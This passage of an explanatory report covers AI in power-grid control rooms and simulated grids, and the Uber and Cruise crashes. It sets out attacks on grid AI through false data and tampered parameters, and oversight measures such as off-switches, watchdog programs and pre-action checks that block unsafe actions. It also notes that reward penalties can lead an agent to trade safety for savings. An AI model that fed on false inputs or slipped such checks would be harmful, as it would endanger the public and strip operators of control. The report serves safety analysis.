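An operator could measure both effects cheaply. Supervisors could remove a known outage from some summaries in a training simulator and count how often staff notice. They could also have staff process requests without the assistant on some days and compare their accuracy over the years. Interface features such as GridOptions' display of evidence for and against each remedy may also help.

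### Idaho's consequence analysis

The analysis by Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, ranks uses of AI by the harm their failure would cause. Stewart and colleagues took ten types of attack on machine-learning systems from a list by the security organisation OWASP and considered what each could do to a particular use. The attacks include feeding the system false data and tampering with the model's internal parameters.

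The team judged the results by nine criteria, including the size and length of a power cut, danger to life, damage to equipment, loss of private data, cost, and how hard it would be for staff to reason about the system afterwards. Ratings run from green, for the lowest consequence, through yellow and orange to red. The team also considered the opposite risk, that a utility without AI works more slowly or misses a hazard.

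| Use | Consequence if the AI goes wrong | Consequence of going without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest (green) | Low |
| Locating faults | Moderate to high (orange) | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest (red) | Moderate |

Predicting equipment failures earns a green rating because the damage from a missed fault usually starts with one machine, and staff often have days or weeks to catch the mistake in an inspection. The software reads a transformer's temperature and vibration and estimates when it will need repair. An attacker who feeds it false readings could cause a needless repair or hide a fault. Maintenance staff could also accidentally train the model to ignore unusual readings when they correct it. Either could lead to a missed fault, which may destroy an expensive transformer.

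Autonomous grid control is at the other extreme, with software that changes the settings of protective equipment and reacts to changes in voltage and frequency by itself. False readings of frequency or phase angle, which measures how far two parts of the grid are out of step, could make the software split a healthy grid or reconnect a line at the wrong moment. Reconnecting parts that are badly out of step can send a damaging surge of current through generators and transformers. Such a fault can spread over a region in seconds, and Stewart and colleagues add that it would be harder to investigate if nobody could interpret the model. They also warn that several AI controllers might react in unison, as the relays and load-shedding devices in Spain did, making the disturbance worse.

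Autonomous control would have the worst consequences if it failed, and the team judges that a utility would be only moderately worse off without it. The case for using AI to locate faults is stronger, because crews who search by hand take longer to find a fallen line that could start a wildfire.

These ratings are expert judgements of how bad a failure would be, and they do not estimate how likely it is. A list of attacks is also an awkward starting point for assessing a tool like Genie, whose most worrying failure is accidentally leaving something out. Stewart and colleagues classify Genie under outage management with software at Entergy Louisiana that they say reroutes power automatically, although a wrong summary and a wrong rerouting would have very different consequences. The team cautions that the same use may deserve different ratings at different companies, depending on how much people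 rely on it.

The controls become stricter as the consequences increase. A message to customers about a power cut can go out automatically, while software that controls a transmission breaker should have human supervision. For low-consequence uses a public cloud service may be acceptable, but the more serious ones belong on the utility's own computers or in devices on the grid. Stewart and colleagues also recommend that:

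- staff can switch off any AI system and return smoothly to manual or conventional control;
- the system falls back to people or a simple rule-based program when its outputs leave expected limits or its confidence is low;
- no critical function depends on a single AI agent, so a utility keeps a conventional controller or a differently designed model as a backup;
- a separate "watchdog" program checks the AI's input data and processing time, and a rule-based checker catches proposals that would break a physical limit.

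When AI predicts equipment failures, periodic reviews and human approval of costly repairs would cover much of the risk. Autonomous control needs nearly everything on the list. But human approval fits it poorly because a protective relay, for example, has to act within milliseconds, before anyone could read a request. People can instead approve a range of settings in advance, and a conventional device can block anything outside it.

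The team advises utilities to introduce AI in stages. The software first runs alongside human staff without affecting their decisions, then makes recommendations for them to approve, and only later acts alone. As an example, the team suggests that the software could move to the last stage once 99 per cent of its recommendations had proved correct. That record would be weak evidence that the software is ready for high-consequence use if the trial included no emergencies.

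### Guidance and reporting rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In a 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, it advised companies to use AI to support trained operators, to test it and protect its data, and to teach staff its limits. Stewart and colleagues also cite a NERC warning that people often assume AI reasons as they do. The white paper is guidance, so companies are not required to follow it.

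In August, Huffman (2025) reported in *TAIGR* that Idaho National Laboratory had launched a programme to find and reduce the risks of AI in grid management. A month later, Stewart and colleagues found that existing standards did not fully address risks specific to AI, and that there was no standardised way to test AI for every situation on the grid. They also cited a RAND study which found that operators can make mismatched decisions when only some of them have AI assistance. Because neighbouring control rooms have to coordinate, a company cannot solve that problem on its own.

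New York's regulators went beyond advice on 17 September 2026, when they launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). The audit began with a demand for information, so there were no findings at launch about how well the software works. Utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and what type of model they use, such as conventional machine learning or generative AI (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, in mid-November.

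The commission's chair said AI had already brought some benefits to New Yorkers but also carried risks. Officials' concerns included privacy and fabricated answers. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the current uses. Such an inventory would show that a utility uses a language model on outage reports, but to judge the risk, the regulator would also need to know who checks the answers and how often they are wrong.

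Many utilities may be unable to supply that information. In October 2026, an expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's assessment, unsupported by a survey. Wilden also reports that AI outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI, so poor traceability is a commercial problem as well as a regulatory one.

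### What a usable decision record contains

Xie's research review calls for records that show who or what made each decision. The missing outage on line A is a good test of such records, because the outage could have disappeared at any of five points and an investigator would need to find out which.

| What may have gone wrong | What the record must hold |
|---|---|
| The request for line A never reached the assistant | A time-stamped copy of the outage data available at that moment |
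| The search did not find it | The engineer's question and a list of the documents that the search returned |
| The language model left it out | The full answer, the output of each agent, and the versions of the model and its instructions |
| The engineer overlooked it | What the screen displayed, what the engineer accepted or changed, and when |
| The study used another list | The study's input file, its result and the name of the person who approved the switching |

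The record has to include the original answer as well as the question, because running the question again later may not reproduce that answer. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and the vendor may have replaced the model in the meantime.

Stewart and colleagues want AI tools to give operators short explanations, such as which voltage limit prompted a change. These help an operator judge a suggestion on the spot, but a language model's account of its own reasoning is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer. An investigator should give more weight to the list of retrieved documents than to this explanation. Similarly, a recorded click on "accept" proves that somebody approved a plan but is weak evidence that they checked it.

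Outage information is confidential in California, so the public could not inspect most of these records. A regulator or accident investigator could inspect them if the contract with the vendor guarantees access to the model versions and the agents' outputs.

Records can also prevent accidents if someone uses them before anything goes wrong. A simple program could compare each summary with the outage database and flag every relevant request the summary leaves out. In the example, it would have flagged line A before the engineer approved work on line B.

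## AI agents that operate simulated grids

Genie and GridOptions leave decisions to control room operators. Researchers have also built AI agents that run a grid by themselves, nearly always in a simulator. Much of this work grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French system operator RTE began in 2019. Entrants submit a program, and the organisers test how long it can keep the power on in a simulated grid.

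### How the competition works

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules of the 2020 edition. Each run covers one week in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the complete current state of the grid, including the flow on every line, each power plant's output and each node's consumption, but it does not know future conditions. Demand and renewable output keep changing, crews take lines out for maintenance, and other lines fail without notice.

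The agent can change how much the power plants generate, which is expensive, or change the layout of the grid, which is cheap. Layout changes include switching a line on or off and reconfiguring a substation. Each simulated substation has two busbars, the heavy conductors to which lines, power plants and customers connect. Moving some connections from one busbar to the other can split the substation into two nodes. Power then takes different routes, which may relieve an overloaded line elsewhere.

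Finding a good layout is hard because there are so many. A substation with n connections has 2^(n−1) possible arrangements. A substation with ten connections has 512, and two of them together have 262,144. Agents in the 2020 competition could choose from more than 70,000 layout actions and could also adjust generators.

The simulator also limits how often an agent can switch the same equipment and how many things it can change at once. After a fault, the agent must wait a few hours before reconnecting the line. As on a real grid, a line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically. The run fails as soon as any customer loses power, which makes the competition stricter than real operation, where load shedding is allowed.

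Scores run from −100 to 100. An agent that causes an immediate blackout gets −100, and one that does no better than leaving the grid alone gets 0. Surviving the whole week earns 80 points, and the last 20 are for cutting operating costs. The 2020 organisers averaged each agent's scores over 24 test weeks. The first edition, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), instead rewarded spare capacity on the lines and gave zero for any run that ended in failure.

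### Results since 2019

The 2020 competition attracted more than 300 participants. One track tested how agents coped with sudden line outages, and the other tested how they coped with unfamiliar shares of renewable energy. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both, scoring 59 and 51. The organisers' rule-based program scored about 25. No team earned any of the points for cutting costs, so the highest score achievable in practice was 80.

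Every leading agent failed to finish the same nine of the 24 weeks in the outage track, and nearly all of those weeks fell in winter, when demand was high. In the renewables track, the seven unfinished weeks all had a large share of wind and solar power, and in some of them that share was slightly above the range in the training data. A program that did not use machine learning came second in that track, less than two points behind Baidu. It simulated a list of 200 useful layout changes before choosing one.

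Winning methods have changed since then. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) traces them from deep Q-learning in 2019, which estimates the long-run value of each action, to a version of AlphaZero in 2022. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind developed for board games, searches several moves ahead. The 2023 winner combined a learned agent with hand-written rules.

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) compares several earlier agents on the grid from the 2022 competition. The best averaged 41 points and typically kept the grid running for a little over four days. A "greedy" program, which simulates the available actions one step ahead and takes the best, averaged 38. Since scores varied by three or four points between runs, the learned agent's advantage was small. Newer agents learn by imitating the actions that worked best in simulation. One of these outperformed agents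 trained by trial and error, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on a European research project.

Agents' results on small and large grids still differ widely. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) tested agents on three grids, each for five weeks not used in training.

| Simulated grid | Average survival of a standard learned agent | Average survival of Dogoulis and Cordy's agent |
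|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 5.8 days | 7 days |
| 36 substations, with scheduled maintenance | 4.8 days | 6.2 days |
| 118 substations, with maintenance and forced outages | 9 hours | 1.5 days |

On the largest grid, a program adapted from the winning entry of 2023 did best, lasting 2.5 days on average. The test weeks were difficult because the simulator could disconnect up to three lines in a single step, well beyond what the N-1 rule covers. The version of the program tested could change only the grid's layout, so it might have lasted longer with control over generators.

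The perfect result on the smallest grid covers only five weeks, too few to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate as high as 45 per cent a week. Reinforcement learning is also known to be difficult to scale to large networks. Mussi and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the grid operators RTE and TenneT, list this among the open problems.

### Trials on real grids

No agent of this kind appears to be switching lines on a real transmission grid without approval. The closest equivalent in daily use is TenneT's GridOptions, which searches possible layouts systematically instead of using a trained agent. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's use on part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. The tool's suggestions often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent with only a few switching actions.

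The software could have produced a new set of strategies every day, but operators need to understand an unfamiliar layout before they can safely use it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, which the team updates about once a month.

All eight users of GridOptions, who are senior operators, took part in a control-room trial. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) report in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* that every operator completed the tasks, though four needed some help. Trust averaged 69 out of 100. Usability scored 92, but only three people rated it, and the researchers had picked two of them for their strong performance in the first round. The trial did not include a situation in which the tool gave poor advice, so it did not test whether operators would notice its mistakes, which is the main concern with automation bias.

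Swissgrid, the Swiss system operator, has gone further with a narrower task, buying the reserve power that corrects differences between planned and actual generation or consumption. Swissgrid (2026) reports that an AI tool called Optimizer Autopilot has chosen and activated this power, called control energy, automatically since the first half of 2025. The tool predicts how much the grid will need and takes the cheapest offers, and operators regularly check the results afterwards.

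Swissgrid's autopilot began as an adviser that control room staff hardly used, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help staff use it more, then automated the whole step. In the first ten months of 2025, activations of one main type of control energy fell by 22 per cent from the same period of 2024, which Swissgrid attributes partly to the AI. Better solar forecasts also reduced the need for control energy that year. The company puts the savings at tens of millions of francs, but that figure does not measure how often the autopilot makes a bad choice or how serious the consequences are.

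### How an agent learns to respect limits

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action. An agent rewarded only for low costs will learn to run lines dangerously close to their limits. Designers can prevent this in several ways.

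The simplest is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The agent then tries to maximise the expected total of

r − λc

where r is the ordinary reward at each step, c measures how badly the grid breaks its limits, and λ sets how much that matters. The weakness is that the agent can trade safety for savings. Suppose a blackout costs 1,000 points, and a certain action saves 5 points but raises the chance of a blackout by 0.4 percentage points. The expected penalty is only 4 points, so the agent learns to take the risk. A much larger penalty would stop it, but might also make the agent so cautious that it runs expensive power plants when the grid doesn't need them.

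A constrained approach separates reward and safety by having the agent maximise its reward subject to a ceiling on the expected total of the safety cost c. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, use this method on simulated grids of 36 and 118 nodes. They base the safety cost on the share of nodes with voltage outside its limits and the share of overloaded lines. A graded cost makes learning easier than a strict rule would, because it reflects how bad a result was and not only whether the action was allowed.

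Their system also has a language model that suggests corrections to poor decisions from earlier runs. The simulator tests each correction before the agent learns from it. The combined system kept the simulated grid running longer and broke fewer limits than the reinforcement learning versions the team compared it with.

However, the ceiling applies to an average. A limit of one overload per 1,000 steps still allows about two in a simulated week, and both could happen during the same storm. Averages are a poor measure of blackout risk because a few rare events cause much of the total harm.

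Designers can also restrict which actions the agent may choose, both in training and afterwards. Dogoulis and Cordy's software first removes actions that the grid's operating rules forbid at that moment, such as switching a substation again too soon. A learned model then predicts the worst line loading that each remaining action would cause. On the largest grid, this cuts a library of 73,357 actions to a shortlist of 512, from which the agent chooses. The agent acts only when the most heavily loaded line passes a set threshold.

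Using a loading threshold and a shortlist of actions prevents pointless switching and saves a lot of computing. But a threshold based on current loading can miss a breach of the N-1 rule, and the shortlist depends on a learned prediction, which could rank a dangerous action as safe.

### Checking an action before taking it

A pre-action check blocks any action whose calculated result would break a limit, whether or not the agent has learned to be careful. The top ten teams in both tracks of the 2020 competition all simulated actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues concluded that the teams using reinforcement learning did not fully trust its decisions alone.

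Many checks use a simplified calculation known as linear, or "DC", power flow. The flow of power along a line between two points is

f = b(θ₁ − θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the phase angles at the two ends of the line, or how far the alternating voltage at each end runs ahead of or behind a common reference. Power flows from the end that is ahead to the end that is behind, and a larger difference in angle means a larger flow, just as water runs faster down a steeper slope. The number b measures how easily the line carries power.

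At every node, the flows leaving along the lines must add up to local generation minus local consumption. For a whole grid, engineers write

f = BAθ and p = Aᵀf

where A lists which nodes each line connects, B contains the b values, and p is the net power that each node supplies. The software knows p from measurements or forecasts. It solves for the angles, then calculates the flow on every line and compares it with the line's rating, the most power the line can safely carry.

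The equation is a linear approximation. On a line without losses, the true flow depends on the voltages at both ends and on the sine of the angle difference. The equation assumes that every voltage is normal and replaces the sine with the angle. Replacing the sine overstates the flow by about 0.5 per cent at a difference of 10 degrees and by nearly 5 per cent at 30 degrees.

Consider three identical parallel lines that together carry 240 megawatts (MW). They connect the same two points, so they have the same angle difference and carry 80 MW each. If one fails, the angle difference grows until the other two carry 120 MW each. The control room's records give each line a rating of 125 MW, so the grid passes the N-1 check. But suppose the records are wrong and each line can carry only 100 MW.

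| State of the grid | Flow on each line | Recorded rating of 125 MW | True rating of 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines in service | 80 MW | Passes | Passes |
| One line lost | 120 MW | Passes | Fails |

The software calculates the flows correctly in both cases, but under the true rating the two remaining lines are 20 per cent overloaded. If a relay then disconnects one of them, the last line has to carry all 240 MW. Nobody would notice the error on a normal day, because each line carries only 80 MW, which is well within either rating.

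In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) measured how much such errors weaken a check on a simulated grid with 14 nodes. When the model was correct, no unsafe action passed, as expected, since the same model defined which actions were unsafe. When the true ratings were 5 per cent below those in the model, about 10 per cent of unsafe actions passed. When they were 20 per cent below, as in the example, about 30 per cent passed. With random errors of up to 20 per cent in measured demand, only about 6 per cent passed, because errors at different nodes partly cancelled out.

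The exact percentages depend on the grid and on which actions the experiment included. The more useful general result is that ratings that are all too high are worse than readings that are wrong in both directions. With a safety margin that treats every 125 MW line as a 100 MW line, the check in the example would catch the error, but the three lines could carry at most 200 MW under the N-1 rule, down from 250 MW. More expensive power plants might have to supply the difference, even on days when the recorded rating was right.

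A second calculation does not help if it uses the same faulty records. Xia (2026) argues in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that a check that relies on the agent's own data gives no independent assurance. An independent check of the line in the example would need something like a temperature sensor or a crew to inspect it.

Linear power flow also leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it could not have warned of the Iberian blackout. When Spain's operators reconnected ten lines that day, each line carried less power, so a linear check would have shown only an improvement. A full AC calculation includes voltage but takes longer. NESO, Britain's system operator, found that linear power flow was good enough for optimising around overloaded lines, but that AC methods were still too slow for planning within the day or a day ahead. It also said it was critical for control-room tools to use matching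 models of the network.

In the design that Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe, GridOptions screens a huge number of layouts with linear calculations, then uses a full AC calculation to test the 20 to 30 best strategies against the loss of any single element. This final check runs on the same commercial software that TenneT uses in its normal operations.

### Language-model agents

Language models can read an operator's request in ordinary English, but they are unreliable at long calculations. GridMind, a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, therefore uses a group of agents that interpret requests and pass the calculations to conventional engineering software (Jin and Kim, 2025). The software finds the cheapest way to run power plants within the grid's limits and tests the grid against the N-1 rule.

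If an operator asks what would happen if a certain line were lost, the language model has to identify the line, choose the right program, called a solver, and give it the right inputs. The solver then computes the power flows, and the model explains the result. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes another agent that uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane and check which equipment might fail. The laboratory presents the system as a co-pilot for operators.

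Jin and Kim found that GridMind gave correct solutions on standard test grids with every language model they tried, and that smaller models did about as well as larger ones. That makes sense if the solver, rather than the language model, does the difficult mathematics. Even when the solver is accurate, the model can give it the wrong line or yesterday's grid data, or leave an important case out of its summary.

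*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the most dangerous pairs of line or transformer failures in a simulated grid with 39 nodes. The grid had 46 elements that could fail, which made 1,035 possible pairs. Each agent could run the power-flow calculation on only 80 of them and had to report the 20 worst. A hidden program then compared its report with the true ranking.

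The limit of 80 is artificial on a grid this small, where a computer could quickly check every pair of lines. A limit makes more sense on a real grid, since one with 5,000 lines has about 12.5 million pairs. The team repeated the test with eight patterns of supply and demand, and credited the agent only for cases it had both checked and reported.

| Method | Average share of the 20 worst cases checked and reported |
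|---|---|
| Simple rule: check pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, did best among the language models, but its results varied widely between the eight patterns. The simple rule easily beat GPT-5.5 and found the single worst case every time. GPT-5.5's loss is surprising because the language models could use the rule as a tool. GPT-5.5 could have scored 52 per cent by requesting the rule's ranking and checking the first 80 pairs. Qwen3.5 scored the same as a different ranking tool, apparently because it just followed that tool's list.

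Command-R found 13 per cent of the worst cases but failed because it usually did not submit a report. Mistral-Nemo submitted reports but used only about a third of its permitted checks. Both problems would be easy to miss if testers assessed only whether the final answer sounded sensible.

The agents could also try to make the grid safer by changing the output of power plants, but none of the language models tried. A scripted program that adjusted their output reduced the severity of the worst cases by about 8 per cent.

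OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, and they may well do better. The test is also limited because it uses linear power flow, which ignores voltage. Even so, the practical lesson for developers is to have conventional software rank the dangerous cases and let the language model add cases to that list but not remove any.

### Do simulation results carry over to real grids?

Operators have good reasons to doubt that success in a simulator predicts success on a real grid. L2RPN agents receive a complete and accurate picture of the network at every step, while FirstEnergy's staff in 2003 did not know that their alarms had failed. The agents also act only once every five minutes, and the Iberian grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds, so the entire collapse could fall between two actions. A few dozen test weeks are also unlikely to include the rare combinations of failures that cause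 the largest blackouts.

The same simulator is often used to train an agent, check its actions before they are carried out, and evaluate the results. A mistake in the simulator affects all three steps in the same way, so the agent can score well because of the mistake. Such a test would never reveal the wrong line rating in the example above.

Nobody can deliberately cause thousands of emergencies on a real grid to test an agent, so simulation will remain part of the evidence. Failures in a simulator are informative even when successes are not, because an agent that cannot keep a simplified grid running for a week with perfect data is not ready to run a real one. It is more useful to ask how to make the tests more realistic than to dismiss them.

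In closed-loop testing, the agent's action changes the simulated grid, and the changed grid becomes the agent's next input, so small errors can build up as they would in practice. L2RPN already does this in a basic form. A more demanding test would use a separate, more detailed simulator that the agent has never trained on. It would include voltage swings lasting seconds, missing readings and real protective relays connected to the computer.

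The European project AI4REALNET has built some of the tools needed for such testing. CORDIS lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios for AI in power grids, railways and air traffic control. The project's software introduces failures and measures how well the system recovers. People can also take part in the simulations, which lets researchers study their workload and trust. These are still simulations, but they cover how operators and software interact, which an L2RPN score does not measure.

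National laboratories can add physical equipment to simulations. Idaho National Laboratory's TAIGR programme for testing grid AI has access to a full-scale test grid that runs at up to 138 kilovolts. Huffman reports that a workshop for the programme led to AMARANTH, a project funded by the US Department of Energy to examine weaknesses in the data and design of AI systems. Several equipment makers at the workshop acknowledged that they had no systematic way to assess the risks of their AI products.

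A physical test grid can reveal problems that a simulator's designers never thought to include, such as wrong relay settings, slow communications and faulty sensors, but it cannot reproduce a cascading failure across several countries. TAIGR is also voluntary, so a company that suspects its product is weak can avoid it unless utilities make testing a condition of purchase.

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) argues that "probably safe" is not good enough for power grids and calls for mathematical guarantees, not just test results. The SAGEflex project at the University of Oxford is working towards such guarantees for a different part of the grid. It belongs to Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA that aims for quantitative safety guarantees.

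SAGEflex deals with electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in homes and communities. Small changes in when these devices draw power could together provide as much flexibility as several large power plants, but there will be millions of devices, too many for one central computer to direct. The researchers want many learning agents to coordinate them instead. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, system operators have not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees. The researchers plan to write precise safety requirements, a series of increasingly difficult test problems, and software for designing and comparing agents. The announcement contains no results.

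A quantitative guarantee might be that the chance of overloading a local cable stays below one in a million per day, provided that the model of the network is correct. The overall chance of an overload is then at most the chance given a correct model plus the chance that the model is wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the cable's recorded rating is too high, the overall bound is about 1 per cent, however small the proven figure is. In that case, measuring the cable would improve safety far more than a stronger proof.

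## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

Companies have also tested driving systems on public roads, where failures can hurt people, unlike those in a simulated power grid. In March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just hit, then dragged her 20 feet.

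Uber's software did not predict that Herzberg would cross the car's path until it was too late. Cruise's software lost track of the injured woman and dragged her under the car. Arizona prosecuted the person in the Uber car's driver's seat. The Cruise car had nobody in it, and the company paid penalties for leaving the dragging out of its reports.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which could run only on routes the company had mapped in advance. The system steered and braked by itself, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to override it. The car was therefore at the "acts unless stopped" level on the ladder of autonomy.

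At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road with no crossing nearby. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to show how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
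| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

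Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the crash. The problem was how the software used the sensor data.

Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions every time it changed the object's classification. Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time, but the software usually treated her as stationary because each change left it with a single position and no way to calculate a speed. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

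The software also did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted that Herzberg would cross if it had classified her as a pedestrian for long enough to measure her movement, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

### Why the car did not brake in time

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, a feature called action suppression, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began.

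After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. Braking could not do so because Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. The system instead sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The rule against braking merely to soften a crash made a large difference. A car that travels at speed u and brakes steadily at rate a has a speed v after distance d given by

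v² = u² − 2ad

When the system registered the emergency, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second and was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking steadily at the maximum rate Uber allowed would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph. In practice, the impact would have been faster than that, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber also limited how quickly they could do so. Even so, a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact.

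Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but this system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

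### The safety driver and the company

Vasquez had a phone near the bottom of the centre console, and records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

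Vasquez told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show and was checking work messages on a company phone. In both accounts, she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin reacting in time to prevent the crash.

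The Board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It attributed three contributing causes to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers, and a lack of protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

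Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, without a background in safety management. In the autumn of 2017 the company stopped putting a second person in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person might have noticed Herzberg or told Vasquez to look up.

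Cameras inside the cars filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones and probably missed others. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

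### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. By then Uber had sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

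Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, offers a way to understand this result. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, even if that person had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which a misleading indicator light led operators to believe that an open valve was closed, and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which happened after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a situation they had rarely practised.

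The punishments in Arizona fit this pattern closely. Only Vasquez received a criminal conviction, although engineers had chosen the one-second pause and the rule against braking to soften a crash, and managers had removed the second person. Uber had also given her the job of monitoring automation for failures. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at this and that complacency grows as failures become rarer.

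The argument applies less well to control. The operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading instrument, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road, a working brake pedal and training that covered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. She also knew that Uber banned phones. Long, dull shifts explain why a driver's attention might drift, but they do not fully excuse streaming a television show.

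An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg that night. But Uber had made only occasional checks and had still caught 18 drivers using phones, so a similar crash was likely sooner or later even with a different driver. Elish's argument is therefore a good criticism of Uber escaping punishment in Arizona, but a weak defence of Vasquez, because holding Uber more responsible would not have required treating her as blameless.

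### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with no safety driver or passengers was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars moved forward while a woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

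The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and its left front wheel ran over her.

Analysts disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have prevented it. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, safety engineer Koopman (2024) uses Exponent's data to argue that immediate braking would have prevented contact.

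The woman landed about 21.5 feet in front of the car when it was travelling at 18.4 mph. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about half the acceleration of gravity, or 0.7 times gravity if the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. A car can brake that hard on a dry road, so Koopman's claim is plausible for a computer that reacts almost instantly, though not for a human. Koopman also points out that the car had more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking through its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

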